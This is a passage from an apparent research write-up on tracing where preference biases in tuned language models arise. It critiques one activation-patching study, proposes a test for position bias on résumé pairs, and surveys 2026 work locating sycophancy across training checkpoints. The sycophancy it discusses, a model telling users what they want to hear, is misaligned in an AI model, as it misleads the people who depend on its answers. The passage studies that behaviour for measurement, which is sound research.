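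The evidence for this is thin. Copying base activations into the tuned model changed little, so the altered layers did not seem necessary for the tuned model's preferences, though they were sufficient to shift the base model's. A regression picked out only layer 8, and with a negative coefficient, meaning that patching produced smaller gains when tuning had moved that layer's activations further. Chaudhury also describes the tuned model as a product of supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference training. It covers one pair of small models and doesn't test order or identity.

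To study position bias with this method, a researcher would give both models the same résumé pairs in both orders. If $p/c$ were much larger in the tuned model, and copying one tuned layer into the base model raised $p$ but left $c$ unchanged, tuning would have added a position signal at or before that layer. If the ratio were already the same in the base model, the researcher should look for the source of the bias in pretraining.

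Work on sycophancy is further along. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which directions from early pretraining still steered the finished model, and another in which OLMo 2's directions for misleading cues mostly formed during SFT. Its own design uses 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages to test whether an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions the final model will answer sycophantically, beyond what that checkpoint's ordinary answers predict. The equivalent question here is whether a base model's $p$ on a résumé pair predicts the tuned model's $p$ on the same pair after controlling for $c$.

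Public checkpoints make this feasible. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses 13 from five lineages, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists released stages of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Tülu 3 8B is convenient because it starts from Llama 3.1 8B, and several of the patching studies described earlier examined that model's instruction-tuned version.
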